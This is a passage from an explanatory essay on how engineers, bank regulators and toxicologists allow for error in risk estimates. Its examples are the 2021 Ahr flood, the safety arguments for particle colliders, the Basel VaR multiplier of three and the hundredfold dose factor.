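| 10,000 years | 4.4 | 10.8 | 38.5 |

The three curves differ little at one year, where data are plentiful, but by a factor of nearly nine at 10,000 years. The theory helps by reducing an open choice among curves to the choice of a single number, but the 10,000-year estimate depends heavily on that number.

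Fifty years of data do not determine the shape parameter $\xi$ well. At five exceedances a year, the analyst has 250 values. The usual estimate of $\xi$ has a standard error of about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{250}$, so if the true shape is zero, the 95 per cent interval is about ±0.12. Even with the scale known exactly, the 10,000-year level could then be from 6 to 23. With only the 50 annual maxima, the interval is about ±0.19, which is nearly the full range of shapes in the table. Large floods also tend to cluster, so 250 of them are less informative than 250 independent values. Raising the threshold makes the data fit the theory better but leaves fewer values to estimate from.

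### The Ahr flood of July 2021

The Ahr is a small river in western Germany that flows into the Rhine. According to *Das Ahr-Hochwasser im Juli 2021* (2023), from the local yearbook Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler, the highest flow measured at the Altenahr gauge before July 2021 was 236 cubic metres per second (m³/s), in 2016. Other floods of recent decades had reached between 145 and 214 m³/s. The state water authority used such measurements to estimate the 100-year flow at 241 m³/s. German authorities often use the 100-year flood to mark out flood plains and size flood defences, according to *Peak discharge values in watercourses* by the Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment agency.

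On 14 July 2021 heavy rain caused a flood in the valley that destroyed the gauge before the water peaked. The authority later estimated the peak at 900 to 1,000 m³/s, about four times the 100-year flow (Ludwig, Ehmele and colleagues, 2023, *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021*). The flood killed 134 people in the valley.

Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022), in *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, fitted a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to the annual maxima from 1946 to 2019, then fitted it again with five older floods added. They left the 2021 flood out of both fits and used each fitted curve to estimate how rare that flood was.

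| | Measured floods only | With older floods (90 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, ξ | 0.06 | 0.26 (varying from about 0.1 to 0.4) |
| 100-year flow, m³/s | 227 | 315 (269 to 365) |
| 1,000-year flow, m³/s | 322 | 609 (465 to 795) |
| Return period of the 2021 flood, years | Over 100 million | 8,700 (2,600 to 58,700) |

The first curve fitted the 74 years of measurements very well, but it gave the flood a return period of more than 66 million years. An analyst who checked the fit would have found no reason in the measured floods to doubt that estimate.

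A house in Dernau, downstream of the gauge, has marks from the floods of 1804 and 1910. Researchers had already used such marks and reconstructions of the old river channel to estimate a flow of about 500 m³/s at Altenahr in 1910. For 1804, Vorogushyn and colleagues scaled down an estimate for Dernau to get about 1,090 m³/s at Altenahr, with a range from 850 to 1,440. The official calculation had used neither flood, because the continuous record began only in 1946.

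To include the old floods, Vorogushyn and colleagues had to fill in flows for the years without measurements. They drew these values at random from the measured years, keeping them below a threshold set by the historical floods. They repeated this 10,000 times while varying the uncertain flows of the old floods. The procedure assumes that ordinary years in the nineteenth century were like ordinary years since 1946.

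A return period of 8,700 years is probably still too long. If it were right, the chance of another flood of that size within the 217 years after 1804 would have been about 1 in 40. This calculation is slightly unfair, because people studied the Ahr so closely after it had flooded. But the floods of 1804 and 1910 also fell outside the curve's 90 per cent interval. Geographers found signs in the river's sediments of at least three other floods of comparable intensity in the past 1,500 years, in 1804, in 1910 and around the end of the fifth century, according to idw's *Sediments of the Ahr river show recurring high-magnitude flood events* (2026). With the 2021 flood, that makes four, or about one every 375 years. Sediments are a rough gauge, since they put the 1910 flood in the same class as the 1804 flood even though it had about half the flow, but they suggest a much shorter return period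 than the curve does.

The water authority has since raised its estimate of the 100-year flow from 241 to 434 m³/s, using floods from 1804 to 2021. The new figure is well above Vorogushyn and colleagues' estimate of 315 m³/s, partly because the authority included the 2021 flood. Including the flood that prompted the recalculation tends to overstate the danger, but leaving it out discards one of the two largest floods known.

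### Why more years may not be enough

The simplest explanation for the first estimate is that the record was short. By the rule of three, 74 years without a flood of a given size show only that the yearly probability of such a flood is below about 1 in 25. The fitted curve's apparent extra precision came from the assumption that the largest floods follow the same curve as the others.

Most of the Ahr's annual flood peaks come in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1910 and 2021 all came in summer. Vorogushyn and colleagues suspect that different processes cause the extreme floods, such as a very rare weather pattern, or ground that sheds water in an unusual way under extreme rain. If so, fitting one curve to both kinds would be a mistake, because the many winter floods would determine the shape of a tail that consists of summer ones. If such summer floods occur on average three times in 218 years,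 a 74-year record has more than a one in three chance of containing none. The researchers recommend fitting a separate distribution for each cause, though each would then have fewer data.

The process can also change during the record. Emil Gumbel, who pioneered the use of these methods on floods, warned in 1941 that they require data without any systematic change of climate. Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that warming of 1.2 degrees had already made an event like that of July 2021 1.2 to 9 times as likely. In their own simulations, a further 2 degrees increased the rainfall by 18 per cent and the flood peak at Altenahr by 39 per cent. People also changed the valley by building a railway with several bridges along it in the 1880s. These bottlenecks may be why the water at Dernau rose much higher in 2021 than in 1804, although the flow was similar. A designer therefore has to adjust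 an old flood mark for changes in the valley before using it.

With a heavy enough tail, even an average becomes unreliable. If $\xi$ is 0.5 or more, the variance is infinite, and if $\xi$ is 1 or more, so is the average. A recorded average can mislead even when the true average is finite. Suppose losses are never smaller than 1 and have a Pareto tail with $\xi = 0.9$. The true average is 10, but half of it comes from the largest 0.1 per cent of losses. In 100 recorded losses, there is a 90 per cent chance that none is that large, and the recorded average will then typically be 5 or less. Someone who budgets from that recorded average will set aside far too little money, although the record will seem to support the budget.

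Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes on risk, argues that people constantly make this mistake with heavy-tailed quantities. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), he and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo applied extreme value theory to 2,000 years of wars. They found that the true average death toll of the largest wars was considerably higher than the recorded average. Their warning applies more to wars, epidemics and some bank losses than to the Ahr. When the shape is 0.26, a river's average flood is well defined and only the extremes are hard to estimate.

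### How statisticians respond

Physics sometimes sets an upper limit on a load when the data are too few to establish one. A water tank can't weigh more than it does when full, and waves in shallow water break before they grow past a certain height. Such a limit is much better than one from a negative $\xi$, which is only an estimate from the same few data. But it helps only if it is reasonably close to the loads that matter. Cirillo and Taleb used the world's population as the upper limit on deaths in a war, which keeps the average finite but is too high to be reassuring. For the rain of July 2021, some of the German weather service's forecasts had shown an average of 78 millimetres over the wider region, where 55 fell, so any physical limit is probably well above the actual rainfall.

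Analysts can also pool records from many places. Ludwig and colleagues used a climate model to simulate 12,500 years of weather. In the simulation, rain as heavy as that of July 2021 over about 6,000 square kilometres fell somewhere in central Germany about every 5 years, but fell on the region hit in 2021 only every 100 to 200 years. A valley may therefore have few extreme storms on record mainly because they happened to fall elsewhere, and records from neighbouring valleys can help estimate its risk. But nearby gauges record some of the same storms, so 100 gauges with 70 years of data each provide less information than 7,000 years at one gauge.

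Ludwig and colleagues also pooled river gauges. At 355 gauges in another German state, they compared the estimated flows for rarer floods with the 100-year flow. By that comparison, the Ahr flood, at 2.3 times the revised 100-year flow, still has a return period of roughly 5,000 to 10,000 years. This evidence is weaker than it looks because no gauge has run for 5,000 years. The flows for such rare floods are themselves extrapolations, and averaging across 355 gauges does not remove an error they share. At one gauge on the Erft, a neighbouring river, the flood reached 7.3 times the 100-year flow, and Ludwig and colleagues doubt whether a return period based on short records is meaningful there.

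Archives and sediments go back much further. Leipziger Zeitung's *When the floods swept across Europe* (2026) reports that historians have used more than 1,000 entries from chronicles, account books, deeds and letters to reconstruct 16 major floods in Europe between the winter of 1341/42 and the end of 1343, four of them with return periods of 500 to 1,000 years. A study by Stephan Harrison, Mark Macklin and others, described by SciTechDaily, found that at least 12 floods on the Rhine in about 8,000 years probably exceeded modern peaks. A flood on the upper Severn in Britain in about 250 BCE was an estimated 50 per cent larger than the damaging one of 2000.

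Such records can show that a modern estimate is too low, as on the Ahr. They are less useful for making a precise new estimate, because people recorded disasters but not ordinary years, and the climate and the river channels have changed since. The floods of the 1340s also suggest that rare floods come in clusters, so a community that has just had its 500-year flood can't assume it is safe for a while.

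Finally, statisticians can include their uncertainty about a distribution's shape in their estimates. Simple extreme value methods had given no particular cause for concern in Venezuela before December 1999, when more than 410 millimetres of rain fell in one day, almost three times the earlier record. *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003) uses the case to question whether such catastrophes are really unforeseeable. *A Fully Probabilistic Approach to Extreme Rainfall Modeling* argues from the same data that any method that ignores uncertainty about the model and its predictions is bound to be too optimistic.

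The level 10.8 above the threshold is the 10,000-year level if the shape is exactly zero. An analyst with 50 years of data might think that −0.1, 0 and 0.1 are equally likely, which is a modest doubt for a record of that length. The load can never reach this level if the shape is −0.1, but it does so about once in 300 years if the shape is 0.1. The average of the three yearly probabilities is about 1 in 900. Doubt about the shape thus turns the 10,000-year level into a 900-year level, because the chance of a heavy tail adds far more to the risk than the chance of a light one removes. An engineer who uses only the best estimate of the shape will therefore usually design for too low a load.

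### When a fixed margin does better

A designer might reasonably conclude that the tail is unknowable and instead multiply a better-known value by a fixed factor. German authorities do this for some maps of extreme floods. Vorogushyn and colleagues report that authorities multiplied the 100-year flow by 1.26 on the Ahr, and that Lower Saxony uses a factor of 1.6. The Ahr's official 100-year flow of 241 m³/s gives an extreme flow of about 304 m³/s, less than a third of the flow in 2021. Floods there exceeded roughly 300 m³/s three times in 218 years.

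The factor of 1.26 still relied on a guess about the tail. In the table of levels above, the 10,000-year level is 1.2 times the 100-year level for a shape of −0.2, 1.7 times for a shape of zero and 3.1 times for 0.2 (all measured from the threshold). Anyone who picks 1.26 to cover very rare floods in effect assumes a tail with an upper limit, but doesn't write that assumption down, so nobody can check it against the flood marks. The factor also multiplied a 100-year flow that was too low.

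A fixed margin can be the better method when a load has an upper limit. With a shape of −0.2, the load can never rise more than 5 above the threshold. A factor of 1.5 on the 100-year level gives 5.3, which covers every possible load. The designer doesn't need a precise estimate of the shape, which could easily be wrong with only fifty years of data. Engineers can often create the limit themselves, though not for a river. Hansson gives the safety valve on a steam boiler as a classic safeguard. As long as the valve works, it keeps the pressure from reaching extreme values, and it probably accounts for part of the good record of safety factors in boilers.

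A margin based on the worst known case would also have worked better for the Ahr than the curve or the factor. When Vorogushyn and colleagues simulated the 1804 flood in today's valley, the water covered almost as much land as in 2021, and far more than the official map for extreme floods showed. That map had shown relatively little danger to built-up areas at Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, where 69 of the 134 people who died had lived. Vorogushyn and colleagues suggest basing the extreme flood maps on something like a 1,000-year flood, and adding the outline of the largest reliably documented flood or a realistic worst case. They admit that nobody can know whether a better map would have saved lives. A margin based on the worst known case needs no estimate of $\xi$, but a future flood can exceed it, just as each record flood exceeded the previous record.

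Engineers now have to design the Ahr's new bridges for a 100-year flow about twice the previous estimate, according to the minutes of a Bundestag committee, *Kurzprotokoll 48. Sitzung* (2023). That is still only about half the flow of the 2021 flood, so they should also consider what the bridges will do in a larger flood. In 2021, debris blocked the old bridges and raised the water behind them. A bridge that lets debris through would make the next flood less damaging, whatever its return period.

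## Allowing for error in the risk calculation itself

The first curve fitted to the Ahr's floods gave the flood of July 2021 a return period of more than 66 million years. An error in the curve is a much more likely explanation than such extreme bad luck. Before the flood, an analyst could have allowed for this possibility by estimating how likely the calculation was to be wrong, and how likely a huge flood would be if it was.

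Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the event that the argument in a safety report is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

A safety report gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in the argument is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure.

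The calculation for buildings with gross errors had the same form, except that it allowed for a blunder in the building rather than a flaw in the argument. The correction matters only when the calculated probability is very small. If the calculated chance of an accident is 10 per cent, adding one in a million makes no difference.

### How often arguments are wrong

Ord and his co-authors divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory may be inadequate, the model built on it may leave out something important, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. If mistakes in calculation are independent of the rest, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

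$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

where $T$, $M$ and $C$ stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation.

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because his theory left out heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left a lithium-7 reaction out of their model. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

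Ord and colleagues use several rough indicators to estimate how often such failures occur. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but Cokol and colleagues estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on it. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, and audits have found errors in about 88 per cent of spreadsheets.

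These figures make a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw look optimistic, but they measure different things. Most spreadsheet errors cannot matter much, or companies would have stopped using spreadsheets. An analyst who counts every slip as a flaw gets a high $P(\neg A)$ but must also use a low $P(X \mid \neg A)$, because most slips don't change the conclusion. Using a broad definition of "flaw" for the first probability and a narrow one for the second would exaggerate the risk.

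### The collider case

Ord and his co-authors applied their formula to particle colliders. Some people feared that collisions might produce a strangelet, a clump of an unfamiliar kind of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Others feared a black hole that would swallow the planet. The usual reply is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

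In 1999, Dar and colleagues used this reasoning to put the chance of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States producing a dangerous strangelet below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. That figure has to be multiplied by the chance of disaster given an error before it can be compared with the risk estimate, so Ord and his co-authors are too quick to say that it would easily overshadow the estimate. The product exceeds 2 in a billion only if the chance of disaster given an error is above about 1 in 1.5 million.

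In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe it. They repaired the argument using estimates of when planets form, and concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year. Ord and his co-authors rightly take this as evidence that experts can miss a serious flaw. But the repaired argument put the maximum risk lower than the original had, so the case also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

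Giddings and Mangano had just published a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, giving three arguments that any black holes it produced would not endanger the Earth. First, several theories imply that small black holes evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth, which has survived. Third, if they were stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

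Ord and his co-authors considered this much stronger than a single argument but still not enough. They supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the probability of disaster then has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety case is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no good reason to assume it was that low.

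### The chance of disaster if the argument fails

Ord and his co-authors call $P(X \mid \neg A)$ the hardest term to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. With a report that claims one in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the total is:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
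| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

For buildings, investigators could in principle estimate this number by finding the ones with gross errors and counting how many fell down. Nobody can do that for colliders. The most natural substitute is the probability a well-informed person would have given before reading the report, since a worthless argument should leave that person's opinion unchanged. With this substitute, applying the formula keeps people from moving too far from their earlier opinion on the strength of one argument. That is sensible, but they still need an earlier opinion to start from.

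In the strangelet case, disaster would require strange matter to be more stable than ordinary matter, the collider to produce negatively charged clumps of it, and the clumps to interact strongly enough with ordinary matter to grow. Someone who gives each of these three conditions a 1 in 10 chance, given the ones before it, gets 0.1 per cent, which is just inside the limit of 0.15 per cent. At 1 in 5 each, the result is 0.8 per cent, more than five times the limit, and few people could defend choosing one of these guesses over the other.

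When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, nearly any alternative figure is higher, because there is very little room below it. This answers the objection that an error could as easily make the true risk lower than reported. In the last row of the table, however, the flaw makes no difference.

A more worrying objection is that the formula seems to forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and his co-authors answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end in disaster, so the two risks cancel. This answer is harder to apply to colliders, because physicists had described possible mechanisms but had little reason to think that any of them was real. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the Challenger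 launch, considers the objection irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. The claimed probabilities are indeed that large, but people can still dispute where they came from.

The argument for allowing for error in a risk calculation could also be wrong. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it is wrong and readers should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, and a 10 per cent chance that it is right and the risk is one in a million. The overall risk is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

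The formula is therefore more useful for rejecting extreme claims than for producing an estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists never published odds for a black hole disaster at the LHC, but that Mangano once spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$. The overall probability can be that low only if the chance of an error in the physics, multiplied by the chance of disaster given that error, is also below $10^{-40}$. No one can be that sure of any argument in physics. The LHC has collided protons since 2009, but if Tegmark and Bostrom are right, its record so far is weak evidence about the danger.

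A second argument can reduce the chance that every argument is wrong, but arguments that rely on the same theory can fail together, as the separately written programs did. Ord and his co-authors also recommend having other people repeat the calculation, having a separate team look for errors in it, and testing the method on smaller, more frequent accidents for which it also makes predictions. Testing the method this way is probably the most valuable check when such accidents exist, but there are none for colliders.

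### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

Hansson reaches a similar conclusion without estimating how likely the calculation is to be wrong. His example is the *Titanic*, whose hull had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People believed the ship was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

Suppose a shipbuilder produces a convincing design for an unsinkable ship. The chance of sinking is tiny according to a probabilistic analysis, and lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved according to a cost-benefit analysis. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong, and if they are, the result would be disastrous. He doubts that anyone could accurately adjust a calculation for the possibility that it is mistaken.

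The formula shows how much such a mistake could matter. Suppose the lifeboats cost 10 million dollars and would save 2,000 people if the ship sank. If the calculated chance of sinking over the ship's life is 1 in 200,000, the lifeboats cost a billion dollars per life saved. But suppose there is also a 1 in 20 chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and that in that case the ship has a 1 in 50 chance of sinking. This adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of sinking, and the cost per life saved falls to about 5 million dollars, which many governments would pay.

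The 1 in 20 and the 1 in 50 are made up, as Hansson would presumably object. But an engineer who refuses to make such guesses can't say when to stop adding barriers. The lifeboats might also fail for an unforeseen reason, so by the same reasoning the ship would need a second set. In practice, the engineer has to judge roughly how far to trust the analysis and weigh that against the cost of another barrier.

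Lifeboats are worth having because they work whatever makes the ship sink. A collider has no equivalent, since no later barrier remains if the Earth is destroyed. The only ways to reduce the risk are better arguments or not running the experiment.

### Multiplying a bank's losses by three

Another way to allow for error in a calculation is to multiply its result by a fixed number. The Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) sets out such a rule, which banking regulators from the leading economies agreed on. A bank could use its own risk model to estimate its value-at-risk (VaR), defined here as the ten-day trading loss that it had only a 1 per cent chance of exceeding. It then had to hold capital of at least three times the average of that estimate over the previous 60 business days, or the latest day's estimate if that was higher.

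Some banks protested that their risk models were precise and needed no factor. The committee replied that the capital had to last through a long period of bad markets, and that the risk models had weaknesses:

- extreme price moves are more common than the bell curve implies;
- the future may not resemble the past;
- the estimates use positions at the end of the day and miss trading during it;
- exceptional events do not appear in the risk models;
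- banks use simplified methods to value complex products such as options.

The committee did not derive the factor of 3 from these weaknesses or say how much of it was for each one. However, GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* reports that comparisons with banks' actual trading results suggested a factor of 3 was adequate, and that banks' stress tests also influenced the decision. In December, after testing the rules on the portfolios of several major banks, the Basle Committee (1996) confirmed the factor. Regulators could raise it to as much as 4 for a bank whose losses exceeded its estimates too often.

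A mathematical justification came afterwards. Gerhard Stahl, a German statistician, published it in May 1997 in *Three Cheers*, a short article in *Risk* magazine. He used Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can stray far from its average, whatever the shape of its distribution. Values at least $k$ standard deviations from the average each contribute at least $k^2\sigma^2$ to the variance, so

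$$\sigma^2 \ge k^2\sigma^2\, P(|X-\mu| \ge k\sigma) \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(|X-\mu| \ge k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{k^2}$$

If the distribution is symmetric, at most half of this probability is on the side of losses. To keep the chance of a larger loss to 1 per cent, set

$$\frac{1}{2k^2} = 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = \sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$$

Under a bell curve, the corresponding loss is 2.33 standard deviations. The ratio is $7.07/2.33 \approx 3.03$, so if a bank wrongly assumes a bell curve but has the right standard deviation, multiplying its calculated loss by about 3 covers it for any symmetric distribution.

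The close match with the committee's number is partly luck. Without the assumption of symmetry, the one-sided version that Mercadier and Strobel describe, Cantelli's inequality, allows a probability of $1/(1+k^2)$, so the loss is 9.95 standard deviations and the factor is 4.3. If the distribution is symmetric and has a single peak, a sharper inequality due to Gauss lowers the factor to 2.0. All three sets of assumptions are reasonable, and someone could have justified a factor of 2 or 4 nearly as well.

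A more serious limitation is that the derivation allows for error in the shape of the distribution but not in its standard deviation. Banks estimated the standard deviation from past prices, and the rules allowed them to use as little as one year of data. If the standard deviation quadruples after a calm year, the 1 per cent loss is $4 \times 2.33 = 9.3$ of the old standard deviations even under a bell curve, well above the 7.07 that the factor covers.

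Banks could also influence the estimate that regulators multiplied. Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries (1998) argued in *The Cost of Conservatism* that most methods already underestimated VaR, and that the rule could reward banks for underestimating it as much as possible. If a bank's estimate is a third too low, multiplying it by 3 gives only twice the true value.

### "25-standard deviation moves"

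By August 2007, one of Goldman Sachs's hedge funds had lost 27 per cent of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, explained that it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators took this to mean an event that happens once in 100,000 years.

Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, worked out what it would mean under a bell curve. A loss of 5 standard deviations should occur on one trading day in about 14,000 years, and a loss of 8 less than once in the history of the universe. For 25, the waiting time is about $10^{135}$ years. They asked whether investors would prefer the people looking after their money to be incredibly unlucky or just incompetent. (Their paper also supports the point about error rates. When they calculate the chance of two such days in a row, they square a percentage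 as if it were a probability, which makes the answer 10,000 times too high.)

In a footnote they dismiss the defence that real losses have heavy tails, arguing that even moving the decimal point by a hundred places would make no practical difference. But heavy tails can move it further. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed model, a loss of 25 standard deviations occurs about once in 300 years. Several in a row would still be hard to explain, even with heavy tails. A better explanation is probably that the risk model's standard deviation was far too small for that August. If the true value was twenty times as large, each loss was only 1.25 standard deviations, which happens about one day in ten.

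Taleb makes a related argument in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. Two of its partners blamed a "10 sigma" event. Under a bell curve, the chance of such an event is about 1 in $10^{23}$, so the event is evidence against the bell curve and doesn't excuse the collapse. Suppose that beforehand an observer had given the t distribution only a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Under that distribution, a loss of that size has a probability of about 1 in 4,800, so after one such day the observer should be almost certain that the bell curve is wrong. This argument applies the reasoning of Ord and his co-authors after the event has happened.

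The regulators' factor applied to banks' trading, so the Goldman fund's losses did not test it, but it failed too. When the Basel Committee revised its rules in 2009, it said that most banks' trading losses in the crisis had been significantly higher than the minimum capital the old rules required. It then made banks calculate a second VaR using data from a period of severe stress, multiply it by at least 3 as well, and add the result to the first.

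In 2016 the committee replaced both with expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5 per cent of losses. Banks must base it on a period of stress and allow more time for positions that are hard to sell, but the multiplier is only 1.5. Countries have been slow to adopt the new rules, and the European Union has postponed them to 2027. Expected shortfall takes more account of extreme losses, but Danielsson and Zhou (2017) find that forecasts from small samples are extremely uncertain, and that expected shortfall is less accurate than VaR.

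### Dividing a dose by 100

Toxicologists have used a fixed factor for longer. They take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divide it by 100 to get a daily dose that should be safe for people. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people is 0.5. *Safety Factors and Exposure Limits* (Hansson, 2010) defines a safety factor as the largest burden not believed to cause damage, divided by the largest burden allowed, which fits both chemical doses and loads on a bridge. *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) compared the two fields and found no sign that engineers and toxicologists had ever discussed their factors with each other, although they faced similar problems, such as how to separate natural variation from ignorance.

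Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the factor of 100 in 1954. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013) trace its history in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*. The number was arbitrary, and at first it was meant to cover differences between animals and people, differences among people, and the possibility that chemicals in food might reinforce each other. By the early 1980s toxicologists no longer used it to cover chemicals reinforcing each other, because they had little data and the number of combinations was unlimited. They treated the 100 as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people, multiplied by a factor of 10 for differences among people.

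In 1993 Andrew Renwick split each 10 again, into a part for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and a part for how sensitive the tissues are to it. A programme of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a modified version the next year:

| Source of difference | Renwick | WHO programme |
|---|---|---|
| Animals to people: absorbing and removing the chemical | 4 | 4 |
| Animals to people: sensitivity of tissues | 2.5 | 2.5 |
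| Among people: absorbing and removing the chemical | 4 | 3.2 |
| Among people: sensitivity of tissues | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Product | 100 | about 100 |

Renwick chose the parts so that they would multiply to 100. He admitted that his limited data would have supported a factor of 10 for the first row alone, but keeping the total at 100 avoided what he called "a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants". Code writers had similarly kept their new partial factors close to accepted practice. Still, splitting the factor into parts allowed researchers to compare each part with data.

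### What the checks found

Small animals use more energy per kilogram than people do and usually get rid of chemicals faster. This difference in size alone accounts for a factor of about 4 in rats and 7 in mice. A factor of 10 therefore leaves only 2.5 for every other difference between rats and people, and 1.4 for mice. The results that Martin and colleagues collected show how often this is too little:

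| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Dose of 61 cancer drugs that kills a tenth of mice, divided by the largest dose patients tolerate | Above 10 for 37% of drugs |
| The same for rats | Above 10 for 19% |
| The same for dogs | Above 10 for 3% |
| Healthy adults outside a tenfold range of sensitivity | 162 in a million |
| Premature babies in their first week who take over 3.2 times as long as the average adult to clear a drug | 70% |
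| The same for children over two months | None |
| Chemicals that need a total factor above 100, starting from rats | 15 to 20% |

The last figure is Martin and colleagues' own calculation from the analysis they considered soundest. Other analyses of rodent data gave figures from less than 5 per cent to nearly 40 per cent, depending largely on the distributions the researchers chose. The data are also limited because cancer drugs are meant to kill cells, doctors inject them into very ill patients, and the tests are short.

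A chemical that needs a factor above 100 is not necessarily harming anyone, since people may take in far less than the limit. But the starting dose can be harmful even if the animal test showed no harm. If a dose harms one animal in ten, a test on ten animals has a 35 per cent chance of showing no harm. With 50 animals, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. A poor experiment therefore tends to produce a higher limit, much as a poor VaR estimate could lower a bank's capital. Toxicologists increasingly start from a statistical lower bound on the harmful dose instead, so that a small study gives a stricter limit.

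Later work mostly suggests that a factor of 10 is too small to cover differences among people. Varshavsky, Rayasam and colleagues (2023), in *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility...*, cite a WHO analysis that needed a factor of 42 to be 95 per cent sure of protecting 99 per cent of people, and 14 to protect 95 per cent. The analysis used data mainly from healthy adults. California's environmental agency already uses about 30, and used 60 for benzene. *Population-Based in Vitro Hazard and Concentration–Response Assessment of Chemicals* describes a test of 179 chemicals on cells from 1,086 people. For about half the chemicals, the concentration that affected cells from the most sensitive 1 per cent of people was within about a factor of 3 of the typical one, but for some it was more than 10 times lower.

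*The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* calls it a misconception that uncertainty factors are arbitrary, and explains that regulators often need different factors for different chemicals because the data differ. One could also defend the factor of 10 by pointing out that the WHO figures compare sensitive people with the typical person, while regulators start from a dose that did no visible harm even to the more sensitive test animals. This argument helps only if the test animals varied enough to include sensitive ones, and breeders try to make laboratory animals alike.

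The two approaches can give similar answers. *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data*, a 2026 assessment of the industrial chemical HFPO-DA, calculates a daily limit of 0.001 milligrams per kilogram using conventional factors and 0.0005 using probability distributions instead. It adds that the US Environmental Protection Agency has not yet made the probabilistic method part of its rules. A fixed factor is quicker to apply, and *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* suggests that people use such rules largely because they are simple and decisions cannot wait.

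### Why one factor was easier to check

Toxicologists could check their factor because they had many chemicals to compare. The ratio between a rat's sensitivity and a person's is fixed but unknown for any one untested chemical, but the ratios for hundreds of chemicals form a distribution. A regulator can then choose a factor that covers, say, 95 per cent of them. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, recommends this approach and adds that the factor should be larger if the distribution is uncertain. The ratios also stay the same when a regulator publishes a new limit.

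Bank regulators had many daily trading results, but few came from crises. By the rule of three, a year of 250 trading days without a loss above three times VaR shows only that such losses happen on fewer than about 1 day in 80. Data from more banks would not have helped much, because a crisis hits most banks at once. The trading results that supported a factor of 3 in 1996 also came from calmer markets than those of 2008, and from different portfolios, because banks had since changed what they held, partly in response to the rules.

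Splitting the factor also helped, because a toxicologist who learns that newborns clear a drug slowly knows which part of the 100 to raise. The Basel Committee had used a single multiplier of 3 to cover five weaknesses, so a bank that improved its treatment of options could not tell how much of the 3 it still needed for market crises. The later rules include stress and hard-to-sell positions in the calculation itself. That may justify the smaller multiplier, but the rules have not yet been through a crisis like that of 2008.

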